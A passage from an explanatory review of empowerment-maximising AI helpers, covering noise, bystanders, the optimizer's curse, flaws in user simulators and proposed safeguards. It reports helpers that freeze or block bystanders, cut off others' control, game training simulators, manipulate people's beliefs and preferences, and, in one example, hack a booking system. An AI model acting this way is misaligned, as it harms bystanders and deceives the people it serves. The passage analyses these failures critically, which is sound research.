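Cannell suggests giving the future about as much weight as people do, but warns that too much emphasis on the short term breaks the link between power and value. He also proposes using learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term. This seems sensible, but it loses part of empowerment's appeal, because the helper must now learn when a person wants to land and what they want to spend their money on.

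Cannell also thinks that the values that differ most from empowerment are the ones most likely to drift as people change. The same reader replied that these values determine what kind of future people end up with, so how they drift matters a great deal. If someone saves for 40 years to build a house by the sea, the saving looks much the same as anyone else's, and only the spending shows what it was for.

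### Keeping only the "meaningful" options

Could a helper discard the worthless options without learning anyone's goals? Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Impoverished Empowerment* (2009), limited the number of action sequences that an agent may retain. They wanted a calculation that an animal could plausibly carry out and that could look further ahead, but they also reported that the sequences left over were particularly "meaningful". The procedure has three stages:

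1. Compute empowerment in the usual way for all short action sequences, typically of fewer than six steps.
2. Sort the sequences into a fixed number of groups with the information bottleneck, a method that compresses one variable while keeping as much information as possible about another. Here it compresses the action sequences and keeps information about where they end.
3. Keep one representative sequence from each group and discard the rest.

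In one walled grid, an agent that can move in four directions has 64 three-step sequences, but they lead to only 16 places. If the procedure can keep 16 sequences, it keeps one route to each place and loses no empowerment. If it can keep only 12, it drops the four places that the agent can reach in the most ways. When Anthony and colleagues reduced 4,096 six-step sequences to four, each of the four ended in a place that no other sequence reached.

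The procedure can also build long sequences out of short ones. To look 15 steps ahead, the agent selects 16 five-step sequences, extends each by five steps, selects 16 of the results, then extends and selects once more. It examines 33,792 sequences instead of more than a billion. The selected sequences tend to run in the main compass directions and to pass through doors and over bridges, features that a person would probably notice too.

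"Meaningful" here means hard to reach in any other way. A doorway fits that definition, but the definition would also rank a coal cellar with one awkward entrance above a kitchen with entrances on three sides. When an agent must drop some places, and noise doesn't make any of them less reliable, being easy to reach counts against a place. Yet people often build several entrances to a room because they use it a lot.

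Anthony and colleagues used the procedure to select actions, not to score situations, but a helper could apply the same limit to the toggle board. If the helper keeps four sequences, the board and the open rooms both score 2 bits, so the helper still has no reason to open the rooms. If it keeps 16, the board scores 4 bits and is ahead again. The right limit depends on how many goals the person might have, and even that limit only produces a tie.

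Without noise, the grouping is also partly arbitrary, because two neighbouring cells count as no more alike than two cells in different rooms. When Anthony and colleagues replaced each action with a random one 5% of the time, the chosen end points moved further apart, because an agent that slips off course may end up in a cell next to the one it was aiming for. The more widely spread end points are still not necessarily places anyone wants to reach.

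In their later paper, Anthony and colleagues accept that plain empowerment ignores that some states are more worth reaching than others. They address this with the second stage of looking ahead that the program used at the blocked doorway. The program groups sequences that could lead to similar futures. They call each group a strategy. From each group, the program keeps the sequence expected to give the most empowerment afterwards, so an option now counts as meaningful if it leads to many more options.

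This works well in some puzzles. In a larger Sokoban scene, three boxes are stuck in small side rooms, and only 13 of 268 million possible 14-step sequences bring one all the way out. The program kept four sequences in each of 100 runs. Although nobody had programmed it to treat the boxes as important, at least one of the four sequences freed the first box completely in 81% of runs, the second in 43%, and the third in 69%.

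In a chase game modelled on Pac-Man, a player without the second stage didn't try to avoid the ghosts, because a future in which it was trapped counted as much as any other. With the second stage, it fled and survived longer. But it preferred to have a ghost directly behind it, where the ghost's next move was easy to predict. Anthony and colleagues note that this increased the player's control, partly because it could then choose to die at any moment. Being able to walk into a ghost counted in favour of that position, even though the goal of the game was to survive.

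Anthony and colleagues explain that a method without goals can do so well in games because the rules often contain part of the goal. A dead player can't do anything, so keeping options open usually means staying alive. Puzzle designers also have little reason to add objects that don't matter. Homes and computers contain plenty of things that people can change but don't care about, so success in games probably overstates how well the method would work there.

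On the toggle board, counting further options makes the problem worse. Nothing more can happen once the person enters a room, while flipping a toggle leaves the whole board available for the next flip. The four rooms therefore score poorly, even though they are the only places the person might want to go.

To rule out the toggles, a helper needs some information about what people want, but it doesn't need to know what this particular person wants today. In the example, a list of the four rooms is enough. A helper that scores each arrangement by how reliably the person could enter each listed room will open the doors. But somebody has to write the list, and if a possible goal is to set the toggles in a certain pattern, freezing them is no longer harmless.

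## Noise, other people and gaps in the helper's knowledge

The toggles on the board and the doors worked every time. In ordinary life, devices fail and other people change the outcome. This lowers a person's empowerment, as it should. But the calculation also subtracts the helper's own uncertainty about what will happen.

### A switch that sometimes fails

Take a two-way light switch. Up should turn the light on and down should turn it off, but with probability e the light does the opposite. Whichever way the person moves the switch, the uncertainty that remains about the light is h(e), the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. The total uncertainty about the light is at most 1 bit, which the person reaches by choosing up and down equally often. The capacity is the difference:

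C = 1 − h(e)

A perfect switch gives 1 bit of capacity. If it does the opposite of what the user chose 10% of the time, the capacity falls by almost half, to 0.53 bits. It falls to 0.19 bits at 25% and to zero at 50%. Above 50% it rises again, reaching the full 1 bit when the switch always does the opposite, because a user who knows about the fault can choose the opposite setting.

Extra options may not make up for noise. If a remote control has four buttons for four lamps but lights a random wrong lamp a quarter of the time, its capacity is 2 − h(0.25) − 0.25 log₂ 3, or about 0.79 bits, which is less than the 1 bit of a reliable two-way switch.

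The loss is smaller for someone who can see the light and try once more. With the 10% switch, they end up with the wrong result only if both tries fail, which happens 1% of the time, so their empowerment is 0.92 bits. A calculation that uses fixed action sequences still gives 0.53 bits for two tries, because the last movement of the switch decides the result.

The helper can also be a source of noise. Salge and Polani note that a robot can lower a person's empowerment by interfering with the results of their actions, and extend it by responding to them consistently. In one of their simulations, the robot copies the person's movements whenever it has a clear line of sight, which gives the person a lot of influence over where the robot goes, even from across the room. A robot that always moved the opposite way would produce the same empowerment score, because the score depends only on the response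 being reliable. Salge and Polani expect that people could learn such responses and use them as simple commands.

### The helper's doubts count as noise

Now suppose the switch works perfectly and the person has used it for years, but the helper is new to the house. The helper thinks there is a 75% chance that up means on and a 25% chance that the switch is wired the other way round. It therefore gives a 75% chance that moving the switch up will turn the light on. These are the same probabilities it would give for a switch that fails a quarter of the time, so it estimates the person's empowerment at 0.19 bits when it is actually 1 bit.

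Salge and Polani point out that when an agent learns how its surroundings work, uncertainty about the result of an action lowers its empowerment in the same way whether it comes from real randomness, another agent or too little training. This is reasonable for a robot that computes its own empowerment, because a robot that doesn't know what a lever does can't use it on purpose. But a helper that computes a person's empowerment relies on its own knowledge, so it can underestimate the empowerment of a person who knows what the lever does when the helper doesn't.

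The helper could instead compute the capacity for each possible wiring and average the results. Here both wirings give 1 bit, so the average is 1 bit, which is correct for someone who knows how their switch is wired. For fixed action sequences, this average is never lower than the capacity of the blended table, because blending tables can only make different actions look more alike. But it would be too high for a guest who knows no more about the switch than the helper does. The helper therefore needs to know what the person knows about the switch to choose between the two calculations.

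Doubt can also make the estimate too high. Suppose the bulb is dead, so the light is always off, but the helper gives it an even chance of working. The blended table is then the same as the faulty lamp box's and scores 0.32 bits, although the true value is zero. A helper that is confidently wrong can overestimate by much more.

A helper of this kind will favour situations it understands over situations the person understands, though this is an inference from the calculation and not an observed result. For example, a workshop has eight unlabelled levers that each do something different, and the owner, who knows them all, has 3 bits of empowerment. The helper gives each lever a 50% chance of doing what it really does and spreads the rest evenly over the other seven results, so it computes 0.60 bits. A new panel with two clearly documented buttons would score 1 bit. If the helper can fit the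 panel only by removing the levers, it will remove them and reduce the owner's real options from eight to two.

Most of the helpers described so far use hand-written rules that specify exactly what each action does, so they wouldn't make this mistake. Helpers that use learned models are more likely to make it, especially in places the person has arranged in their own way.

Learning can remove this kind of doubt. If the helper watches the person use the light switch once, its estimate rises from 0.19 bits to 1 bit, although the person can do no more than before. However, a helper that only compares the scores of the situations it could bring about next has no reason to watch first. Salge and Polani expect that agents that learn while maximising empowerment may at first avoid complicated new surroundings and other agents. They suggest that such agents will need something like the socialisation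 that animals and children go through.

### Keeping away from unpredictable agents

Other agents are hard to predict. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) simulated how this affects an agent that maximises its own empowerment. Two round agents, each 30 centimetres across, move on a flat surface. At every step, each agent turns by up to 45 degrees and accelerates in its new direction. They bounce off each other without damage. The first agent heads north-east, towards the second, and its score depends on how well it can control its own position and speed four steps later.

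The second agent either turns at random, moves in a straight line that the first agent can predict, or stays still. For each starting position, Salge and colleagues simulated each of 625 sequences of turns ten times and estimated the channel capacity from the results, treating the channel as linear with Gaussian noise.

The first agent's empowerment was the same everywhere the agents couldn't meet. It dropped substantially where a collision with the random agent was possible but uncertain, because the same sequence of turns could then lead to different results. The predictable agent and the fixed one caused much smaller losses. In a few places, contact with the second agent raised the first agent's empowerment, because the push from the collision let it reach more places.

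Salge and colleagues then had the first agent repeatedly pick whichever of five turns led to the highest empowerment. Only three of its plotted paths ended in a collision with the random agent, while many ended in a collision with the predictable one. Nobody had programmed the agent to avoid collisions, and collisions did no harm in this world, so it avoided the random agent only because of the noise. Salge and colleagues add that if collisions could break the agent's motors, it would avoid them all.

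They stress that an agent's empowerment depends on how well its model predicts the other agent, however regular the other agent's behaviour really is. They also distinguish noise that an agent can learn to predict from noise that is truly random. Keeping away from an unfamiliar agent preserves empowerment in the short term, but spending time with it may increase empowerment later if it becomes easier to predict.

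A helper that applied the same calculation to a person would have a reason to keep them away from anyone it couldn't predict, such as a visiting grandchild. The helper might also prefer the person to spend time with people it has observed for longer, even if the person knows others far better. Both points are inferences, because the experiment concerned an agent acting for itself.

Making other people more predictable would also raise the score. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that an agent's empowerment can stay high if others adopt "highly regular or submissive policies". A helper that can influence the people around the person it serves therefore has an incentive to make them keep to a routine or stay out of the way.

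### When a neighbour counts as noise

The method of Shah and colleagues makes this treatment of others explicit. Each agent's actions are a signal to its own sensors, and everyone else's actions add to the noise. With a single reading, the earlier formula for Gaussian noise gains a term Q, the variance that other agents add:

C = ½ log₂ [1 + P / (N + Q)]

In the earlier example with a signal-to-noise ratio of 15, an agent on its own has 2 bits of empowerment. If someone else's actions add four times as much variance as the sensor noise, this falls to 1 bit. Shah and colleagues calculate Q from the range of actions they assign to the other agents when they compute everyone's empowerment, so a strong neighbour can count as interference even while standing still. Two connected pendulums that each maximised their own empowerment cooperated when their strengths were similar, but one came to dominate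 when their strengths were unequal.

A helper can increase one person's empowerment by taking control away from another, even when its model of the situation is correct. Consider a hall light with a switch at each end, where flipping either switch changes the light. The person can see whether the light is on and decides whether to flip their switch. At the same moment, a neighbour flips the other one with probability e. The person's empowerment is 1 − h(e) bits, where h is the binary entropy function, so a neighbour who flips 10% of the time leaves them with 0.53 bits. If the helper disconnects the neighbour's switch, the person has 1 bit and the neighbour has no control over the light.

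Salge and Polani write that control over a shared variable is a limited resource, and that if one agent has all of it, the other has none. Their robot shuts down when a person comes close, so the person gains control over the robot's position in the same area where the robot starts to lose it.

### A user, a bystander and a helper

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (earlier titled *When Empowerment Disempowers*), tested what happens to the person a helper isn't serving. Their test suite, Disempower-Grid, puts a user, a bystander and a helper on a 5 × 5 grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each take the shortest route to a goal, receive one point on arrival and then get a new goal. The helper doesn't know either goal. It learns by trial and error, and its reward at each step is an estimate of the user's empowerment over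 the next three steps.

Yang and colleagues compare each trained helper with one that acts at random. They say that the trained helper has disempowered the bystander if the bystander's empowerment over a whole episode is lower than it is with the random helper. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of helper, and also trained helpers that infer the user's goal and act on it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

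| What the helper can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite this work for a range of 27–56%, which matches the empowerment column in its newest version. That version's headline range of 27–96% also includes goal inference.

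These percentages measure how often the bystander lost influence but not how much, because the definition counts any loss, however small. A helper whose effect on the bystander was just as likely to be slightly good as slightly bad would therefore count as disempowering them in about half the layouts. The generator also starts the user in a spot that is easy to block and places boxes beside it, so the user particularly needs help in these layouts.

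Yang and colleagues examined the layouts where the bystander lost the most. In one, a helper that could only push boxes moved them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode while the bystander kept trying to reach it. In another, a helper that could also pull boxes built a narrow passage and stayed in it until the user came that way. In a third, the bystander started behind a box in a corner. The helper could have moved the box from anywhere but left it there, because freeing the bystander would not have benefited the user.

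Helpers that maximised empowerment disempowered the bystander less often when they could move any box than when they could move only adjacent boxes. Yang and colleagues suspect that the more capable helpers had more ways to help the user and so were less likely to get in the bystander's way.

The two objectives differed most when the helper could freeze the bystander. A helper that inferred the user's goal repeatedly froze a bystander who tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that this helper treated the bystander's movements as noise. They think the empowerment helper had less reason to freeze anyone because its estimate already assumes a bystander who moves at random.

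That explanation is hard to reconcile with the hall light. Assuming that someone moves at random makes them a source of noise in the calculation, and freezing them would remove that noise. Another possibility is that one bystander rarely disturbs the user much within three steps. Rerunning the experiment and changing only the assumption about how the bystander moves would help to decide between these explanations.

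### Which harms remain with a correct model

The grid experiments don't show what a helper with a correct model would do. To estimate empowerment, the computer tries each possible first move and then has the user, the bystander and the helper move at random, but in the actual episodes the user and the bystander plan their routes. The computer also calculates the mutual information with all first moves equally likely, instead of searching for the probabilities that maximize it, as the definition of capacity requires.

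A theorem in the same paper doesn't depend on these simplifications. It concerns "trade-off" actions, which raise the user's present and future empowerment but lower the bystander's. Let δ be the least that such an action costs the bystander, let η measure how much more often the trained helper takes these actions than the random one, and let ε be the most that the bystander can gain from everything else. The bystander loses overall whenever

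η × δ > ε

This result is mostly arithmetic, since someone whose losses exceed their gains ends up worse off. But the losses are real, not errors in the helper's model, so the result applies equally to a helper whose model is perfect.

A better model would therefore not prevent several of the harms. However well a helper understands everyone, if it serves only the user it has no reason to step off the bystander's goal, open the corner or leave the neighbour's switch connected. By contrast, the workshop owner would keep their levers if the helper learned what the levers do.

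Avoiding unpredictable people falls somewhere in between. With better predictions, the helper would find many people less noisy. But a helper that doesn't know what others want can't fully predict what they will do, even if it assigns the right probability to each possibility. Someone who often changes their mind will still lower the computed empowerment of anyone they share a room with.

### Adding the bystander to the score

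The obvious remedy is to count the bystander's empowerment too. Yang and colleagues tried maximising the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, weighted equally, in 110 layouts where an agent has to pick up a key before entering its goal. A helper that maximised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. That share is far higher than in the main experiment, so how often this harm occurs depends heavily on the surroundings.

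In those 106 layouts, the joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in about half (52% according to the main text, but 51 layouts, or 48%, according to an appendix) and made no significant difference in the rest. The increases were small, leaving the bystander's empowerment about 2% higher than with a random helper, according to the appendix. So the joint helper mostly stopped harming the bystander, but gave them little extra influence.

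Across the 106 layouts, the user reached significantly fewer goals with this helper than with one devoted to them alone, and the bystander reached significantly more (p < 0.001 for both). In one layout that Yang and colleagues show in detail, both still did considerably better than with a random helper. Whether the user should accept reaching fewer goals depends on whose interests the helper ought to serve, which Yang and colleagues leave open. They also point out that there is no obviously correct way to set the weights.

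Weighting two people's empowerment equally doesn't guarantee that both keep some control. In the hall light example, if the person and the neighbour each flip their switch 10% of the time, each has 0.53 bits of empowerment, for a total of 1.06. Disconnecting one switch would leave the other person with 1 bit, so a helper maximising the total keeps both connected, but only by a narrow margin. If they each flip 25% of the time, the total is only 0.38 bits, and the helper will disconnect one switch to raise it to 1. The more often both people use the light, the more disconnecting a switch raises the total, and the total is the same whichever switch the helper disconnects.

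A joint objective also requires a model of every bystander, and Yang and colleagues doubt that a helper will know what each of them can do. The helper can make the same errors about strangers' bodies and senses as about its user's, and it usually knows less about strangers. Because the calculation treats ignorance as noise, strangers are at a disadvantage even when the weights are equal. If the helper is sure how the user's switch works but only 75% sure about a stranger's, it counts 1 bit for the user and 0.19 for the stranger. It would give up five of the stranger's switches, which it counts as 0.94 bits in total, to save one of the user's.

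## Acting on a learned model of the person

If the helper treats its own uncertainty as noise, it gives a plan a lower empowerment score. Other errors in a learned model of the person raise scores. These errors do disproportionate harm, because a helper that always picks the highest-scoring plan tends to pick one whose score is too high.

### Why the winning plan looks too good

Suppose a helper chooses the plan with the highest estimated empowerment from 100 plans, each of which would actually leave the person with exactly 2 bits. The estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, so about half of them fall within 0.34 bits of the truth. The largest of 100 such errors averages 2.51 standard deviations, so the chosen plan's estimate averages about 3.25 bits, which is 1.25 bits too high. This overestimate grows with the number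 of plans, from an average of 0.77 bits with ten plans to 1.62 with 1,000, even though the individual estimates are no less accurate.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, three options are all worth zero and the estimates have a standard deviation of one. The option with the highest estimate then looks 0.85 better than it is, on average.

If all 100 plans are equally good, the person loses nothing when the helper picks an overrated one, unless they already have something better. Suppose the helper knows that the person's current home gives them exactly 2.5 bits of empowerment. Each plan has a 16% chance of scoring higher than that, so at least one almost certainly will. When the helper picks the highest-scoring plan, the person loses half a bit of real empowerment for an apparent gain of about three quarters of a bit.

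The problem shrinks when the options really differ, as Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed in a correction to their paper. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this. It concerns language models that test changes to themselves, but the mathematics applies to any noisy comparison:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the estimates, h² is the share of their variance that comes from true differences, and κ is the average maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are plans, which is 2.51 for 100 plans. If the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, h² is one half and σ is 0.71 bits. The top plan's estimate is then 0.89 bits too high on average, but its true value is still 0.89 bits above that of the average plan. Choosing by score is worthwhile in this case, even though half of the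 apparent advantage is error.

Smith and Winkler propose correcting these estimates by Bayesian adjustment, which pulls each estimate towards the average value of such options, and pulls noisier estimates further. Suppose plans average 2 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. A plan in an unfamiliar place scores 3.2 bits with a standard error of 1 bit, and a plan at home scores 2.8 bits with a standard error of 0.25 bits. After adjustment they score 2.24 and 2.64 bits, so the helper chooses the plan at home. But the helper has to know how large its errors are to make this adjustment.

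### Situations the model has never seen

It is hard for a helper to know where its model of a person is wrong, because it mostly sees the person doing what they usually do in the places they usually go. The model may fit those situations well, but empowerment depends on what the person could do in situations the helper might bring about, some of which have never occurred.

A few plans that the model predicts poorly are enough to dominate the choice. Suppose all 100 plans are again worth 2 bits. In 90 of them the person stays in familiar places, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 bits. The other ten lead somewhere new, and the standard deviation is 1 bit. About 97% of the time, the search will pick one of those ten, where the model is least reliable, and score it at about 3.5 bits.

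Errors in a model of a person also don't have to average out to zero. A model trained only on data from someone's good days will overestimate what they can do on every bad day, and the error will be largest for the most demanding plans.

In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) found that the usual checks on a model don't prevent such mistakes. They studied an analogous problem outside empowerment research, choosing cities for refugees so that more of them find work. They built a simulated data set, closely matched to the real setting, in which no way of assigning people could beat random assignment. A standard method learned a model from the data and used it both to choose assignments and to estimate their benefit. The estimate falsely showed employment gains of around 60%.

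Bastani and colleagues also prove that false gains can appear when the model is accurate on new data, stable and well calibrated, and even when researchers choose decisions with one model and evaluate them with another trained separately. A model can have small errors on the decisions people made in the past and large errors on the different decisions it recommends.

When researchers can observe the outcome, a better way to check a matching plan is to assign some people at random and count how many find work among those whose assignment happens to match the plan. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, the developers of one real matching method used this approach to produce estimates that don't depend on a model. Researchers can't measure a person's empowerment this way, because they can count only what people actually attain, and empowerment is a maximum over things the person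 mostly never does.

### How simulated people differ from real ones

Much of the recent evidence on learned models of people comes from user simulators, which are language models that play the user while researchers train or test an assistant. None of the simulator studies below measured empowerment, so they are analogies, but close ones, because a helper built on a language model could easily use the same kind of model to predict a person.

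In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with the same AI service agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with some. The simulated customers gave more information at the start and complained less when something went wrong. For example, 49% of GPT-4o's messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. More capable models did not reliably resemble people more closely.

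The people in this study were also playing a role, so its figures don't show exactly how much the simulator differs from real customers. But a helper that learned from such a simulator would probably overestimate how well people explain what they need. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) provides similar evidence. In psychological decision tasks, language models behaved like consistent, rational agents focused on outcomes, and did not replicate the way people think.

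Simulators also have weaknesses that people may not share. In *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026), one simulator completed 62.8% of its workflows correctly when the assistant reported only whether each attempt had succeeded. When the assistant repeated the details of each attempt, the simulator completed 92.8%, because the replies served as its memory. An assistant that learned from this simulator would learn that repetition is very helpful, whether or not real users need it. When the simulator kept track of its own history, the assistant's style made little difference.

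Other results are more favourable. The simulators in *SimulatorArena* (2025), given profiles of users' backgrounds and writing styles, reached a rank correlation of 0.7 with human judgments in maths tutoring and document writing. In the cooking simulation of *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026), simulated users reproduced most of the differences between kinds of people, including how much they trusted the assistant, but spoke to it much more often than real participants did. Such a simulator may be good enough to rank assistants but still be a poor basis for estimating effective empowerment, which depends on how often the person takes each action.

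### Training against a stand-in

Training an assistant by trial and error on a simulated user rewards whatever works on the simulator, including things that work only on the simulator. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects real users. They trained copies of a small language model, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a language model told to play a user, and the other was the same model trained further on what people had typed to chatbots. Then 283 people compared the resulting assistants on writing tasks.

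The assistant trained with the role-player won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, so people could detect no improvement. The assistant trained with the simulator based on human data won 58.1%. Both had looked successful in simulation. With the role-player as the user, AI judges scored them 88.5 and 88.7 out of 100, up from 68.5 before training. With the other simulator as the user, they scored 72.9 and 82.5. Using a more capable role-player did not significantly improve the results, but using a larger simulator trained on human data did.

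This is hard to reconcile with Zhou and colleagues' study, in which simulators specially trained to behave like users mostly resembled people less than general-purpose ones did. The tasks may explain the difference, because Zhou and colleagues' simulators had to follow detailed instructions about what a customer wanted, which the specialised models did badly, while Suh and colleagues studied open-ended conversation.

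Further training can also worsen an agent's results. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes "user-simulator hacking", in which an agent kept scoring well with the simulator it trained with, while its results with a different simulator rose and then fell. Making the training simulator's behaviour more varied reduced the problem.

Training on simulated users sometimes carries over to people. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant to ask questions before it generates an image. In one simulated test, the share of missing details it recovered rose from 27.7% to 78.2%. They also had 76 people try to reproduce reference pictures. The trained assistant's questions improved the match between the written description and the reference about twice as much as the untrained assistant's did, and people answered 2.8 questions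 per round instead of 4.9. The simulated user only had to answer questions about an image from a full description, so an unrealistic personality was less likely to matter than in a long conversation.

None of the empowerment studies measured how far an estimate from a learned model lies from a real person's empowerment. The nearest case is the coding assistant of Ellis and colleagues. People in the pilot study preferred a looser stopping threshold, which hints that simulated and real programmers differ but doesn't show by how much.

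### Convenient models and wishful thinking

A helper could also end up with a model whose errors favour high scores, which Heitzig and Potham (2025) warn of as "wishful thinking". They worry most about the parts of the model that describe how often people act out of habit, what those habits are, how rational people are otherwise, and what people believe about one another. All of these affect the score and are hard to check.

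Suppose two models fit everything the helper has seen of a person. In one, the person reads the instructions for a new device, and in the other, the person throws them away. The device makes the person more capable only in the first model. If any part of the training rewards high empowerment scores as well as accurate predictions, the training will favour the first model. This can happen without anyone intending it. A developer might train the model and the helper's plans on the same signal, or try models with different levels of detail and keep the one that makes the helper look most useful.

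One precaution is to train the model only to predict accurately, and to freeze it before the helper computes any scores. This doesn't fully solve the problem if the helper decides what to observe, because it may never visit the situations that would prove its model wrong.

*Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) provides a measured analogy to wishful thinking. Researchers trained user simulators to convince a judge that their messages came from real people. When they trained the judge only once, the simulated conversations could become easier to tell apart from real ones, because the simulator learned to satisfy a flawed judge. Retraining the judge along with the simulator prevented this.

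Developers may also make a model unrealistic on purpose. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 design, the robot assumes that people expect it to take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. They write that this is "not for realism" but to give the robot a reason to make commitments, such as labelling its buttons. The model would overstate how much a label helps a person who already trusts the robot and guesses its intentions correctly.

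### Steering, teaching and manipulation

Once a score depends on how people behave, the helper can raise it by changing their behaviour. Heitzig and Potham describe a person's rationality with a number β. In a choice between one action that attains a goal and one that doesn't, with values of 1 and 0, the person picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + e^−β)

A Boltzmann-rational person choosing between two options whose values differ by 1 picks the better one 73% of the time if β = 1 and 95% of the time if β = 3. A robot with an incentive to seek out situations where β is higher can work against the person if it estimates β from how consistent their choices look. Someone who eats the same breakfast every day at home but likes to try new things at a market will seem more rational at home, so the robot will have a reason to keep them at home.

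Effective empowerment can create nearly the opposite incentive, to weaken the person's preferences. In the example with two buttons and a lamp, someone who likes red light and presses the left button nine times in ten scores 0.47 bits. If the helper made them indifferent to the colour, they would press both buttons equally often and score 1 bit. Channel capacity doesn't reward this change, because it doesn't depend on what the person usually does. Heitzig and Potham's measure doesn't reward it either, because it counts each possible goal equally, whatever the person currently wants.

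Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, gives a similar example for assistants that learn from users' approval. A user asks for a table at a fully booked restaurant. Instead of saying so, the assistant persuades the user that they want to eat somewhere else, and the user approves of the result. She adds that if a little persuasion earns approval in training, the system may never learn that a lot of it is bad.

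A helper can also manipulate what people believe about each other. Suppose a fallen tree blocks a lane, and two neighbours could move it together. Each would go out if they expected the other to come, but each correctly expects the other to stay home. A helper could get the lane cleared by telling each of them that the other was on the way. To discourage their robot from lying in this way, Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty on the difference between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the robot's model predicts. However, the penalty would not deter this lie, because once both neighbours believe it, the model correctly predicts that both will come, and their beliefs match the prediction.

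Teaching also changes people, and it can raise the same scores by the same amount. It differs from manipulation in how the change comes about. Someone who has learned to read a bus timetable loses nothing by finding out how the helper taught them, whereas the neighbours would have good reason to ignore the helper's next message if they found out what it did.

Some benefits, such as being able to read a timetable, last without the helper, while others, such as having a robot fetch everything, do not. Heitzig and Potham suggest having the robot assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even to reduce people's power. This should lead it to value lasting skills more than services that stop when it fails.

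### Predictions that change what they predict

A helper that acts on its predictions can make them come true. Suppose it predicts whether someone can manage a bus journey alone. If it predicts a 90% chance, it lets them travel alone, and with practice they manage nine times in ten. If it predicts a 10% chance, it books a taxi, so they get little practice and manage only one time in ten on the rare days when no taxi comes. Both predictions would be accurate, so checking their accuracy can't show that acting on the second keeps the person from learning to make the journey alone.

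Acting on a prediction can make it false. Suppose a helper predicts that someone will forget to take their pills, so it reminds them and they take the pills. If the helper then retrains on the outcome without recording the reminder, it may conclude that this person doesn't forget, and so stop reminding them.

Researchers call such predictions performative. Heitzig and Potham accept that a model used for making decisions will sometimes have to make performative predictions, and suggest counterfactual questions as a possible remedy. The helper could ask how well the person would manage the bus after a month of practice, regardless of what it predicts today. But if it has always booked taxis, it has no data to answer this and will have to let the person try the bus.

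Suh and colleagues face a related problem in training. The assistant's behavior changes as it learns, so a simulator that imitates people's reactions to earlier assistants may no longer be realistic.

### How well the safeguards work

One safeguard is the soft maximisation in Heitzig and Potham's design. In their 2026 version, the robot chooses each action with probability proportional to 2^(β × score), where β is a property of the robot, not the person. With β = 2, each additional bit of score makes an action four times as likely. For the 100 equally good plans, this rule reduces the average overestimate from 1.25 bits to about 0.34.

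Softness also means the robot usually misses a plan that really is better. If one plan gives 3 bits, the other 99 give 2, and the estimates contain no errors, the robot picks the best plan only 4% of the time. Raising β to 5 increases this to 24% but brings back more than half of the overestimate in the first case. Heitzig and Potham's small simulated experiment tested whether cooperative behaviour would emerge, not whether softness protects people from a flawed model.

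The helper can address the errors more directly through pessimism, by keeping several models of the person and scoring each plan by the lowest estimate. If five models make independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits, the winning score among the 100 equal plans is too high by less than 0.2 bits on average. This method also penalizes plans on which the models disagree, which is appropriate if disagreement is a sign of too little data.

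But models that learned from similar data tend to make similar mistakes. Most of the general-purpose simulators in Zhou and colleagues' study made the agent look better than people did, so the lowest figure from several of them would often still have been too high. Dragan recommends tracking uncertainty in learned models of what people want because it helps with accidental correlations, but she similarly notes that it doesn't help when people's feedback is consistently biased.

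Pessimism can also harm people whose abilities are in doubt. The wheelchair user may be able to reach an armchair by holding on to a rail. In one model they can, and their empowerment is 3 bits with the rail and 2.1 without it. In another they can't, and it is 2 bits with the rail and 2.1 without it, because removing the rail frees some floor. A pessimistic helper uses the lower estimate for each option, 2 bits with the rail and 2.1 without, so it removes the rail. It would do better to compare the options within each model and avoid the largest loss, which here is the 0.9 bits lost in the first model if the rail is removed. That rule would keep the rail, but it would also make the helper reluctant to change anything its models disagree about.

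Of these safeguards, only tests with real users can reveal an error that all the models share. Such tests showed that Suh and colleagues' first assistant had not improved and that Pranav M R and colleagues' assistant had. They can be used alongside simulation. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing systems broadly with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. They also recommend evaluating a simulator on different human conversations from those used to improve it. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes choosing plans partly by how clearly real data could later confirm their benefit.

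In testing a helper that maximises empowerment, what is measured matters as much as the number of participants. Approval isn't enough, because people can approve of a result without knowing how the helper got it. In another of Dragan's examples, an assistant hacks a restaurant's system and replaces someone else's booking to get the user a table, and the user is pleased. A better test would give people a range of goals, count how many they attain, and switch the helper off for some of them to see what people can do without it.

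## Measuring what the person can attain instead

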